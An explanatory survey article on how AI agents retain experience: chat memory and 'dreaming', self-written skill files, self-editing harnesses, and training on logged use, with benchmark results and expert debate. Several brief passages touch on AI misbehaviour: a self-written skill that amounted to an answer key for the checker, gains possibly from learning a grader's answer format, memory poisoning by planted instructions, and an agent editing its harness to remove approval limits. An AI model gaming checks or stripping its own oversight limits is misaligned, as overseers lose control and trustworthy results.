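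In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that a different feature, outcomes, raised task success by up to 10 points on its own benchmarks. Outcomes uses a separate grader to check an agent's work against a rubric. Anthropic gave no such results for dreaming, but it advertised a talk at its 2026 developer conference in Tokyo on how memory and dreaming turn Managed Agents into "self-learning systems". Harvey's test may show a measured gain from use, the fifth grade of evidence, but nobody outside the two companies can check.

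### Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and the question of weights

Google, Meta and xAI released similar features within a few months of one another. Gemini began saving facts at the user's request in November 2024 and drawing on past chats in February 2025. Meta AI gained memory in January 2025, and xAI's Grok did in April. Google can also use data it already holds about a person. AI Tool Briefing lists Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube among the sources for Gemini's personalization.

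These products, like ChatGPT's and Claude's memory, remember things without changing a model's weights. The same is true of both companies' dreaming features, although the similarly named sleep phase in Google's research does change weights. If a user deleted all the stored text and the chats it came from, the product would respond to them as it would to a new user.

Remembered text can also affect the weights of a later model through training. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. The memory feature does not depend on this training.

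### An independent test of nightly rewriting

In 2024, Wu and colleagues, who work outside the labs, published LongMemEval, a benchmark for this kind of memory. It consists of long chat histories and questions about what the user said in them. Some questions need facts from several sessions, and others ask about things the user never mentioned, which the model should decline to answer. LongMemEval tests memory for conversation, while *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether experience with earlier tasks helps on later ones.

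*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, November 2026) builds on LongMemEval to test dreaming. Its agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5 with fixed weights and keeps its memory as a list of short summaries with details attached. Each night the model reads the day's transcript and the current memory, then adds, updates or merges entries. This is Zou's own design, not either company's code, but it follows the same steps as their products.

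The agent went through ten simulated days of about 130,000 tokens each, roughly the number of words an American reads or hears in a day. Its memory could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth, about 9% of everything it had seen by then. When the memory went over the limit, a program removed details from the least important entries first. Zou ran each condition on three histories, with 84 answerable questions for each.

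With nightly rewriting of its memory, the agent answered 76% of the questions correctly after the tenth night. Without rewriting, its memory held only the most recent messages that fit, and it answered 14% correctly. On questions that needed facts from several sessions, it scored 71% with rewriting and zero without. The agent with rewritten memory also remembered facts from the first days about as well as recent ones.

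Zou then tested whether the agent used what it knew about the user to help them. Each history contained 12 facts that should change how an assistant helps, none of which the user stated as an instruction. For example, one user only ever had about 15 minutes at a time, which emerged when they mentioned leaving a plant half repotted. An agent that has picked this up should split later tasks into short parts. With rewriting, the agent acted on 64% of such facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and on 53% in tasks of a different kind. Without it, the agent acted on 8% in both. These percentages are rough because each history had only 12 facts, but the gap is wide.

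The comparison favors rewriting in one respect: an agent that keeps only its latest messages is a weak baseline, because ChatGPT and Claude can both look up old chats. Zou did not include a fairer baseline that stored all ten transcripts and searched them for each question. The 62-point gap therefore shows that a good summary beats a truncated log, but not that dreaming beats search.

Zou also left out LongMemEval's questions about time, because mixing several users' sessions had scrambled the dates. The experiment therefore cannot test OpenAI's claim that dreaming fixes stale facts.

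The paper's main purpose was to test the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory that dreams distort the day's events to stop the brain from fitting itself too closely to recent experience, much as engineers add noise to a neural network's training data. Zou corrupted between 5% and 40% of the messages in each transcript before the nightly rewrite, but the agent did not apply its knowledge more broadly in any condition.

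To corrupt the text memory, Zou inserted passages of *Moby-Dick* in some runs. This did little harm, because the model identified the passages as out of place and left them out, even though its instructions didn't mention corruption. In other runs, Zou replaced one or two details in a message with plausible but wrong ones, or swapped in a message from an earlier day. When Zou altered 40% of messages in this way, recall fell from 76% to 60%.

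The correct detail was often still in another message. When at least one intact copy remained, the agent answered 79% of questions correctly if the corrupted copies contained text from *Moby-Dick*, but only 40% if they contained plausible errors. In this controlled test, the model had stored the wrong version as fact and later repeated it, as happened with the bad merge in the marathon example.

Such a high error rate is unlikely in ordinary use, and altering 5% of the messages did not affect overall recall. The result is more worrying for planted instructions, because an attacker would write something plausible rather than a paragraph about whaling. Zou tested false details but not hidden commands, so how often an agent would store a command is still unknown.

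People who study a list of related words often "remember" another related word that was never on it. Zou's agent, which kept its memory as text, never made this mistake. Zou's explanation is that an agent cannot read back a word that nobody wrote into its memory.

Zou also tried to reproduce a result published by Letta, a company whose software lets an agent work through its stored context between requests. Accuracy was 19% without this preparation and 31% with it, a smaller gain than the published rise from about 5% to 36%. This is weak evidence either way because many requests timed out or failed, leaving only 53 gradable answers out of 100 in one condition and 59 in the other.

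Zou suspects that the agent in the main experiment applied facts about its user by reading its notes and using general ability from pretraining, although the experiment did not test this. The planned follow-up would fine-tune a small open model on each day's transcript, which would put the day's experience into the weights.

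## Skill files and instructions that agents write for themselves

Unlike chat memory, which mostly stores facts about a person, a skill file stores a way of doing a task, so it might let an agent do work it used to fail at. People had published about two million skills by the spring of 2026. Skills written by experts clearly help, but agents have a mixed record at writing their own. They do best when they get reliable feedback on whether each attempt worked. Without it, their notes can make them perform worse than they would with no notes.

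### What a coding agent loads, and when

Coding agents load some instructions in every session. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, while OpenAI's Codex and several other tools read one called AGENTS.md. Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI have their own versions. People usually write these files, sometimes by correcting a draft from the agent, and share them along with the code. The whole file takes up space in the context window each time, so it suits short standing rules, such as which command runs the tests.

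An agent reads a skill in stages. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a skill as a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md and may also contain scripts and reference documents. SKILL.md begins with a name and a one-line description, which the agent uses to decide whether the skill fits the task. The agent loads the remaining instructions only if the skill fits. An agent can therefore have many skills installed, and the ones it isn't using take up very little of its context window.

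The file below is an invented example, modelled on a task about river floods in the benchmark.

```
name: flood-frequency
description: Estimates how rare a flood is from a river's past peak flows.

1. Find the highest flow in each year on record.
2. Fit a Log-Pearson Type III distribution to those yearly peaks.
3. From the fitted curve, read off the flow expected once in N years.
```

Suppose an engineer asks the agent which of 40 measuring stations had a ten-year flood last month. The file's description matches the request, so the agent opens the file and follows the steps. Without the file, it would have to choose a method itself and might flag every flow above some threshold. In the real benchmark task, agents passed 1.9% of the time without the skill and 68.5% with it. The benchmark's skill specified the same distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard choice, and gave the exact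 function calls.

A week later, the engineer asks for the hundred-year flood at a town below a dam. The file's description fits this request too, so the agent loads it again. But the method assumes natural flows, and the dam's operators have been holding water back for years. The answer may be badly wrong, though it will look as tidy as the first one. A line in the file telling the agent not to use the method below a dam would prevent the mistake. A hydrologist would probably know to write it, but an agent is unlikely to add it unless something shows that its answer was wrong.

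Anthropic introduced this format, Agent Skills, in October 2025, and added the automatic notes to Claude Code in early 2026. Other companies adopted skills quickly. Li and colleagues tested them in Codex and Gemini CLI as well as Claude Code, and *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used the built-in skill support in two Chinese coding agents, Qwen-Coder and Kimi CLI.

Public collections let people use skills written by strangers. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and 2,014,000 in a later snapshot, although the second figure counts a skill more than once if it appears in more than one kind of source. The median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, and about 60% of the skills they could download consist of that one file. The average skill scored 6.2 out of 12 on their quality scale. The size of a collection is therefore weak evidence that agents are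 getting better, and many of these files contain what a person already knew rather than what an agent learned in use.

### Attempt, judge, extract, store, retrieve

Research on agents that write their own skills mostly follows a pattern set by Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft. GPT-4 chose a goal, wrote a short program to reach it and ran the program in the game. Another call to GPT-4 checked whether the program had worked. If it had, Voyager stored the program with a description, and later retrieved the stored programs that best matched a new goal. GPT-4's weights never changed. Minecraft suits this method because the game shows whether the player has reached a goal, such as obtaining an iron pickaxe.

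Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, applied the pattern to web browsing and software repair, where success is harder to see. Several of them work at Google Cloud AI Research. Their agent starts with an empty store and receives tasks one at a time:

1. Retrieve. The system finds earlier tasks similar to the new one and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.
2. Attempt. The agent does the task, and the system keeps a record of its actions.
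3. Judge. A language model reads the record and labels the attempt a success or a failure, without seeing the right answer.
4. Extract. The model writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Successes supply strategies and failures supply warnings.
5. Store. The system adds the lessons to the store and deletes nothing.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rate of an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and reduced the number of steps it needed. Two earlier methods, which stored only successful attempts, reached 42.1% and 44.1%. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the agent's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%.

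The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on those shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore simulated judges of different accuracy, and found similar results between 70% and 90%, with the best result at 100%. That is encouraging for real use, where nobody labels most attempts. But the simulated judges made errors at random, while a real one may make the same error on every task of a certain kind. The store would then fill with wrong lessons that agree with one another.

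Many systems ask a model to rewrite all of its notes as they grow. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that this can destroy the notes, a problem they call context collapse. *ReasoningBank* avoids it by only adding lessons. In one run that Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe, an agent had 18,282 tokens of notes and was scoring 66.7. At the next step the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 it achieved with no notes.

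Their remedy is to store the notes as separate items and change only a few at a time. One call to the model, the Generator, attempts the task and marks which items helped or misled it. The Reflector then studies the attempt and draws lessons, and the Curator turns these into new or corrected items. An ordinary program merges them into the list, counts how often each has been helpful or harmful, and removes near-duplicates. A single bad rewrite can't erase the list because no model rewrites all of it.

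The table gives results for both methods when the agent learned during the test itself. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and AppWorld consists of tasks in simulated apps such as email.

| Method and test | Model | Without stored lessons | With stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasoningBank*, WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| *ReasoningBank*, WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
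| *ReasoningBank*, SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| *ReasoningBank*, SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| *Agentic Context Engineering*, AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 56.1% |
| *Agentic Context Engineering*, finance, given correct answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| *Agentic Context Engineering*, finance, no correct answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% | 72.9% |

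Zhang and colleagues' main AppWorld score is 59.5%, but that agent had first practised on separate training tasks. An agent that learned only while being tested scored 56.1%, which is a fairer measure of learning from use. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that rewrites its notes, scored 51.9%.

The finance result without correct answers combines two very different tests. The score rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on a test of calculations from company filings, but fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on one where the agent had to label terms in filings with one of 139 categories. In AppWorld, the agent can learn something about what went wrong from whether its code runs or fails, whereas a wrong label produces no error message. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of feedback, and their figures support this.

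Later work has tried to improve both the notes and the procedure for writing them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) claims higher training accuracy than *Agentic Context Engineering* with 4.8 times fewer attempts. Among products, the dreaming feature in Claude Managed Agents is close to this research, since Anthropic designed it to identify workflows that several agents have converged on.

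### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* compares the same agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in fields from hydrology to finance, and a program checks each result. With skills written by people, the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

This gain probably overstates what an ordinary user would see. The organizers chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested most of the same tasks under harder conditions, including one in which the agent had to search 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load and pick out the good ones.

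Even good skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because the skill prescribed one correct procedure without saying when it stopped applying. The longest skills raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 19 points for short ones.

Li and colleagues also asked three of the agents to write their own skills, and all three did worse with those skills than with none.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills written by people |
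|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

An earlier version of the benchmark found a much smaller loss, averaging 1.3 points, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

These poor results are weak evidence about learning from experience. In the first session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills. The first agent had no failed attempt to study and no feedback, so the skills could reflect only its existing assumptions. By contrast, the systems built by Ouyang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues write lessons after attempting tasks.

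Part of the loss also came from the set-up. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs and found that in 10 of 12 runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code run, the agent in the first session produced a correct answer, set it aside as instructed, and used up the run writing the skill.

Other runs failed because of what the skill contained. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The agent-written skill included a critical warning that the scan was in millimetres and a script to convert the units. Both attempts that used the skill ran the script and gave a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, though every other step was correct. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. The task's checker later accepted the millimetre reading too, so the units were more ambiguous than either skill indicated, but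 it is still a bad sign that the agents ran their own script without question.

The best result for a self-written skill is no more reassuring, because the skill was in effect an answer key. The task was to fix a web page, and the agent had listed the page's faulty components and the items the checker would look for. That list would be useless on any other page.

Systems that test skills before keeping them do better. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), one such system, reports 53.4% on *SkillsBench* tasks with skills its agent created and 59.7% with human-written ones. *SkillGLoW* (2026) revises its skills between tasks and keeps a revision only if an agent using the revised library does no worse. Its agents scored 17.2 points higher on average than agents without skills, and improved in all 12 runs. These scores are hard to compare with Li and colleagues' because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve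 Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of its 87 tasks were among the 86 used in an earlier paper, and that some of those 79 had different instructions or skills.

### Longer sequences of tasks

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark to study what happens when an agent relies on its own skills for weeks while adding to and correcting them, which a single task can't show. The benchmark has 166 office and data tasks in 20 families. The eight or nine tasks in a family share a workflow and get harder. The agent starts each family without skills. After each task, it receives a description of what was missing or wrong and can then add, change or delete skills.

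Of the 11 models tested, six improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. The average gain was under two percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 62.7% to 71.1%, while GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 52.4% to 46.4%. Several of the other changes were a single task out of 166, so they are better treated as no change.

Frequent use of skills did not predict success. GPT-5.3 Codex consulted its skills in 85% of tasks and lost six points. Opus 4.6 consulted its skills in only 46% of tasks, and it kept about one skill per family and continued to improve it. Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more than five per family but rarely used them. Zhao and colleagues also observed agents writing faulty logic into a skill and then reinforcing it, so a mistake in the second task can cause errors in the sixth.

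*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences, with 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and healthcare. It compared agents that carried their experience forward with agents that started afresh on each task. Carrying experience forward helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. Errors therefore did not outweigh the benefit over 100 tasks, at least when the agent got feedback from the benchmark's grader after each one.

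They then removed the skill files but let the agent keep its earlier work and feedback in the context window. Across three fields, the two stronger models averaged 0.47 when starting afresh, 0.57 with earlier work and feedback alone, and 0.57 with skill files as well. Nearly all of the gain came from the earlier work and feedback. Skill files did help on tasks with strict output formats or repeated procedures, but earlier work and feedback alone were often better for open-ended questions.

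Skill files are still useful despite that result, because a context window eventually fills up and colleagues can't install each other's. But the result weakens the claim that agents are distilling experience into general methods. Some of the improvement may also be shallow. In healthcare, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions that required an exactly matching short answer, and an agent could achieve much of that gain by learning the answer format the grader accepted.

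Newer methods focus on maintaining skills. *Skill-V* (2026) keeps successive versions of each skill and revises the conditions for using it when the agent finds a counterexample. In the flood example, the town below the dam would be the counterexample, and the revised skill would exclude rivers with dams. The system succeeded on 95.3% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 85.9% in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its skill library was much smaller than those of methods that only add skills. In both simulations, the agent gets a clear signal of whether it has succeeded. *CODESKILL* (2026) instead trains a separate skill manager, which writes and maintains skills for a coding agent whose weights stay fixed.

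### Agents that edit their own program

An agent could also improve its own harness. The best-known attempt is the Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison described in 2025. SICA runs the agent on benchmark tasks and saves the scores. The best version so far then reads the results and edits its own code, for example to add a better tool for changing files, and the cycle repeats. Over these edits, the agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%, with no change to the model's weights.

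The gain is large partly because the first version was basic. Commercial coding agents already have good editing and search tools, so the same process would add less to them. SICA also chose between versions by their scores on the benchmark tasks, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tasks. The benchmark had automatic tests, and a company learning from customers' sessions instead would need some other way to tell which edits had helped.

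No frontier lab appears to sell an agent that rewrites its own harness, the program around the model, in response to use. Claude Code lets the agent write notes and skills, but Anthropic changes the harness by releasing updates. Caution is justified because the harness also enforces limits on the agent, such as which commands need a person's approval. An agent allowed to edit the harness could remove those limits, even if it was only trying to finish a task faster.

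## Whether stored notes and skills count as learning from experience

Chat memory, skill files and harness edits all leave the model's weights unchanged. Some researchers think such a system already learns on the job, or soon will. Others think it only looks things up, and that labs will have to change the weights before a system can improve the way an employee does. They disagree partly about what "learning" means and partly about how much a model with fixed weights can improve as its stored text grows. Experiments could settle much of the second question.

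### The case for text

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, became more optimistic about text as a way for agents to learn in February 2026, after using two coding agents that ran on Codex 5.3 and Opus 4.6. When he gave Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked for earlier projects of his with similar problems. In his example, the agent notices that an unrelated project from two months before ran into trouble because a dataset needed a non-obvious preparation step, and it plans the new work accordingly. Software engineers pick up this kind of knowledge over weeks and months, and Ball struggled to see why the agent's version wasn't learning on the job. This is one user's impression, and he didn't compare the agent with one that couldn't see the old projects. Still, the agent carried a lesson from one project to another without a change to its weights.

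Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, thinks a very simple setup is enough. The agent gets a long context window, all useful feedback goes into the project's CLAUDE.md file, and any section that grows long becomes a skill. Nathan Lambert likewise wrote in August 2025 that the path to continual learning is "more context and more horsepower".

Zvi Mowshowitz gives a practical reason to store lessons as text rather than in a model's weights. Labs release a better model every few months, so a company that had trained its lessons into one model would have to repeat the training on the next or stay a version behind. It could give a folder of skills to the new model the same day. In February 2026 he expected skills and context to be good enough, and thought this would be clear within the year. The labs' products have developed as he predicted. It is less clear whether text is good enough, because agents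 that wrote their own skills improved in some tests and got worse in others.

### Cached text as temporary weights

The economist Samuel Hammond thinks the difference between text and weights is smaller than it looks. Current language models are transformers. As a transformer reads, each of its attention layers computes a "key" and a "value" for every token and stores them in the KV cache. For each new token, the layer computes a "query", compares it with the stored keys, and adds up the values, counting those with the best-matching keys most heavily. The trained weights stay fixed, but the cache changes what the layer does next. Hammond says the model therefore behaves as if the input had updated its weights.

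There is some mathematics behind this likeness. Suppose a prompt contains N worked examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, followed by a new input x. One way to predict the missing answer is to fit a linear rule, y = Wx, by gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error. If W starts at zero, one step of size η on half the mean squared error gives:

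W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

The prediction for the new input is then:

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

A linear attention layer with keys kᵢ, values vᵢ and query q outputs Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q). The two formulas are identical if the keys are the example inputs, the values are the answers multiplied by η/N, and the query is the new input.

For instance, with the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.4, one step of gradient descent sets W to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, which predicts 6 for the new input 3. The attention layer makes the same prediction without changing any of its weights, by computing 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

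The match is exact only under narrow conditions:

- The layer has to be linear. Standard attention passes the comparisons through a function called softmax, which turns them into proportions that add up to one.
- Each example's input and answer have to reach the layer together, and its trained weights must already produce the right keys, values and queries.
- The problem has to be a linear fit with squared error, which is far simpler than learning a trade.
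- One layer performs one step. A model with a hundred layers could manage about a hundred steps this way, while training a network can take millions.

The effect also ends when the program clears the cache. Hammond expects labs that want continual learning to treat the cache as short-lived memory and convert it into a small change to the weights, so that the next session starts with an empty cache and a slightly different model. He doubts labs would gain much from this while better base models keep arriving.

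### Experience that does not fit in a summary

Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposing view in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has to play from those instructions alone. Patel says that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach a model.

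Patel's other examples are closer to office work. When he wrote an essay with a model, the first few paragraphs it wrote were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. After about four paragraphs it began to make good suggestions, but it lost this information about his style when the session ended. Claude Code sometimes undid an optimization it had worked out with him, because the session summary left out the reason for the optimization. He expects summaries to be especially unreliable outside software, where less of the work exists as text.

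He wrote this in June 2025, before skill files and before the background memory of 2026. Both can keep material after a session ends, which addresses part of his complaint. They still rely heavily on summaries, so an agent can lose the reason for a decision in the same way.

The best reply to Patel comes from his own essay-writing example. The model improved within the session because it could see his rewritten paragraphs. A program could save those paragraphs, rather than a description of his style, and load them next time. Examples can convey preferences that a person can't put into words. The saxophone is also hard to teach in writing because playing it depends on breath and finger control, while a language model can already write when a session starts. But saved examples help only if the model can work out what they have in common. Patel could answer that an employee finds the pattern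 by trying things and thinking about what went wrong, and would not need a record of every correction.

In reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that companies don't offer this as an easy feature. He thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers both differences of degree. Patel also came to expect gradual progress. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast piece, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made possible and developers have been improving ever since.

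### Discovery and the need to change weights

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, makes a different objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A longer context window or a better scratchpad helps with keeping track of information. But he says no set of notes could substitute for the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

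Byrnes imagines sealing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Amodei's phrase for very powerful AI) off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with fixed weights would not, however much context they had. He allows that future models might reproduce what such people could do in a minute, and he does not claim that language models can never become superintelligent.

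Byrnes's main thought experiment is about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. A developer removes every trace of the subject from a model's training text, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts of linear algebra depend on one another, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without already understanding matrix multiplication. The model produces each token in one pass through its layers, and the number of layers limits how far it can build one unfamiliar idea on another. On the next pass, it has to interpret the textbooks again with the same weights. A student's brain changes as she reads the same books, so after a few weeks she can understand sentences that were unintelligible to her at first.

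A commenter named Alex gave the best reply, arguing that a model can write down what it has worked out, and those words enter the first layer on the next pass, so its reasoning isn't limited to the depth of one pass. Alex suggested that the model might invent an explanation of matrices that suits it better than the textbook's, and that the cached explanation could then serve much as updated weights would. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write such explanations. Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more text, like the textbook, which it still has to understand from scratch each time.

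Written reasoning clearly helps when each step is familiar. A model can write out a long multiplication that it could not do in one pass, because each line uses only operations it already knows. Nobody has shown whether this works when the operations are new. Byrnes says that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and it would be expensive because it requires training a model from scratch on carefully filtered text. Alex argued that automating AI research might not require learning on this scale, because the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts that models acquire in training. This seems right for a lot of ordinary work too, in which case Byrnes's argument would apply mainly to new fields of knowledge.

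### The zero for long-term memory storage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, which covers linking pieces of information, remembering the gist of events, and recalling things exactly.

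The tests resemble things people do without much effort. A tester might teach the system a procedure for cleaning a dataset, then ask the system to apply it after a week's worth of other experiences. Other tests include recalling a phone number or the plot of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The system has to recall the information in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off.

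Under these rules, a model with fixed weights and no stored text is bound to score zero. The lesson leaves the model unchanged, so afterward it can only guess the phone number. A much more capable model with the same design would also score zero.

ChatGPT already had saved memories and a first version of dreaming in August 2025, so the score of zero does not describe the product as people used it then. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and retrieval as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. They suggest that real long-term memory might be an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Reynolds (2025) also writes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that such methods "fake persistence", but criticizes the scoring because a system with no memory loses only ten points out of a hundred.

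Later products affect the score only if the tester counts stored text as part of the system. The 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory recalled facts about users on most of OpenAI's test prompts, and a skill file could hold the procedure for cleaning a dataset. A product with both should therefore earn some of the ten points. It would have more trouble with the tests that require matching a name to a voice heard two days earlier, because a text note can't store a voice. If the tester excludes stored text, every fixed-weight model still scores zero. No one seems to have published new scores for the 2026 products under either rule.

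In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who helped write the original framework, and Hiscott argue that relying on context is impractical over weeks or months and that a dedicated solution is essential, perhaps through lasting changes to the weights. They consider this the most uncertain gap between current models and AGI, and expect closing it to take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, but probably not a new paradigm.

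### The word and the facts

Whether saved notes count as learning depends on whether the definition requires a change in the weights, and no experiment can settle which definition to use. A commenter asked Byrnes whether an agent that records facts in a database does continual learning. He said it was not what he meant by "real" continual learning, but others could call it whatever they wanted.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a system with fixed weights and a growing store of text to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and relies on a diary. It also offers the reply that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Both comparisons are reasonable, so it is more useful to measure what such a system becomes able to do as its store of text grows.

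Four tests would separate the two sides better than either analogy:

1. Does performance keep rising with experience, or level off after the first few lessons?
2. Does a lesson from one kind of task help with a different kind?
3. Can a later lesson depend on an earlier one?
4. Does the gain survive when someone removes the notes?

### Six months with one editor

Patel's benchmark for learning on the job is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human would. A simpler version is an agent that proposes five clips from each weekly episode of a podcast. The show's editor accepts some, rejects others and occasionally explains why. After 26 weeks, the agent has proposed 130 clips and saved her decisions, along with notes such as "she dislikes clips that open with a question".

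To find out whether the agent keeps improving, the editor could compare its clips with those of a fresh copy of the same model, without the notes, working on the same episodes. The editor should not know which agent chose which clips. This comparison is needed because the company may switch to a better model in month three, which would improve the agent's clips even if its notes were useless. If the notes help, the agent should do better than the fresh copy within the first weeks, and if it is still learning, its lead should be larger in month six than in month two. One podcast would not provide enough data to detect a small effect, because with 50 clips from each agent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten points.

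Patel would expect the gap to stop growing early, once the agent has written down everything the editor can easily explain. A supporter of text would have the agent reread her actual decisions. The transcript of a one-minute clip is about 200 tokens, so all 130 transcripts would total about 26,000 tokens and fit easily in a context window. But they would leave out the speaker's tone and face, which may be what the editor is responding to.

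Byrnes's argument gives less reason to expect notes on an editor's taste to fail. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task just by recombining what they already knew. Matching an editor's taste is probably similar. Suspense, irony and pacing are all covered in the model's training data, so the notes mostly have to record which of them she likes.

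Researchers have run only short versions of the first test, such as Guan and colleagues' sequences of 100 tasks and Zou's ten simulated days. The results show that stored text can help, but not whether an agent would still be improving after six months in a real job.

For the second test, the editor could ask the agent to choose the opening of a written newsletter. An agent that had learned what she finds interesting should do better than a fresh copy, while one that had learned only "keep clips under a minute" would not. Zou's agent applied facts about its user to dissimilar tasks only somewhat less often than to similar ones. This is good evidence that notes can transfer, although those facts were simpler than a person's taste.

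The third test, whether later lessons build on earlier ones, is harder to design. Suppose the agent finds in month two that the editor rejects clips that open with a question, and in month four that she keeps them if the guest hesitates before answering. It might then conclude that she likes to see people think, and start picking moments that neither note describes. Someone could run a second agent through the same six months and delete its first notes halfway through. If the second agent reached the same conclusion just as quickly, the lessons were not building on each other.

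There is little direct evidence on this, and the linear algebra experiment would be a much more demanding version of the same test. A system must at least keep its earlier lessons, and even that can fail. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a model that had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its context. With standard in-context learning, it lost the first language once it was given the second. Frontier models are much larger than the ones in that research and may cope better. Accumulating lessons can also do harm, as when Zhao and colleagues' agents built on faulty skills.

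A text-based agent would fail the fourth test, because without the notes and old clips it would perform as it did in week one. A human assistant who lost her notebook would still know most of what the editor likes. Supporters of text can fairly reply that nobody has to delete the notes, that customers can read and correct them, and that professionals also rely on written records. The test still matters to a lab that wants its next model to be better for other users. To achieve that, the lab would have to gather many editors' decisions and train on them.

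## Training the next model on records of use

A podcast editor's decisions can improve a lab's next model for other editors only if the lab has permission to use them, collects them and turns them into training data. This is batch training on logged use, and users get any improvements weeks or months later, in a new model. OpenAI and Google do this with consumer conversations, and Anthropic made it the default for consumers in 2025. Meta's researchers have published unusually detailed results, which show that training on records of use can change a model's behaviour considerably. The evidence is better for changes in tone and appeal than for new abilities.

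### From a log to a new model

Meta lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create AI characters and chat with them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which Meta deployed to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Each version went through roughly the same steps:

1. Log and filter. Meta records conversations and removes material that fails its privacy and safety checks.
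2. Sample. A program drops near-duplicates and balances the rest. No character can supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is.
3. Judge. Trained annotators read a conversation, pick the more engaging of two replies, and rewrite poor ones.
4. Train a reward model. This second model learns to predict which reply the annotators would pick.
5. Generate examples. Existing models write several replies to each logged conversation, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward if it passes a threshold.
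6. Train the chat model. It first imitates the replies that the program kept, then practises by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring its attempts.
7. Test. For a week, about 10% of users get the new model while another 10% stay on the old one. Companies call this an A/B test.

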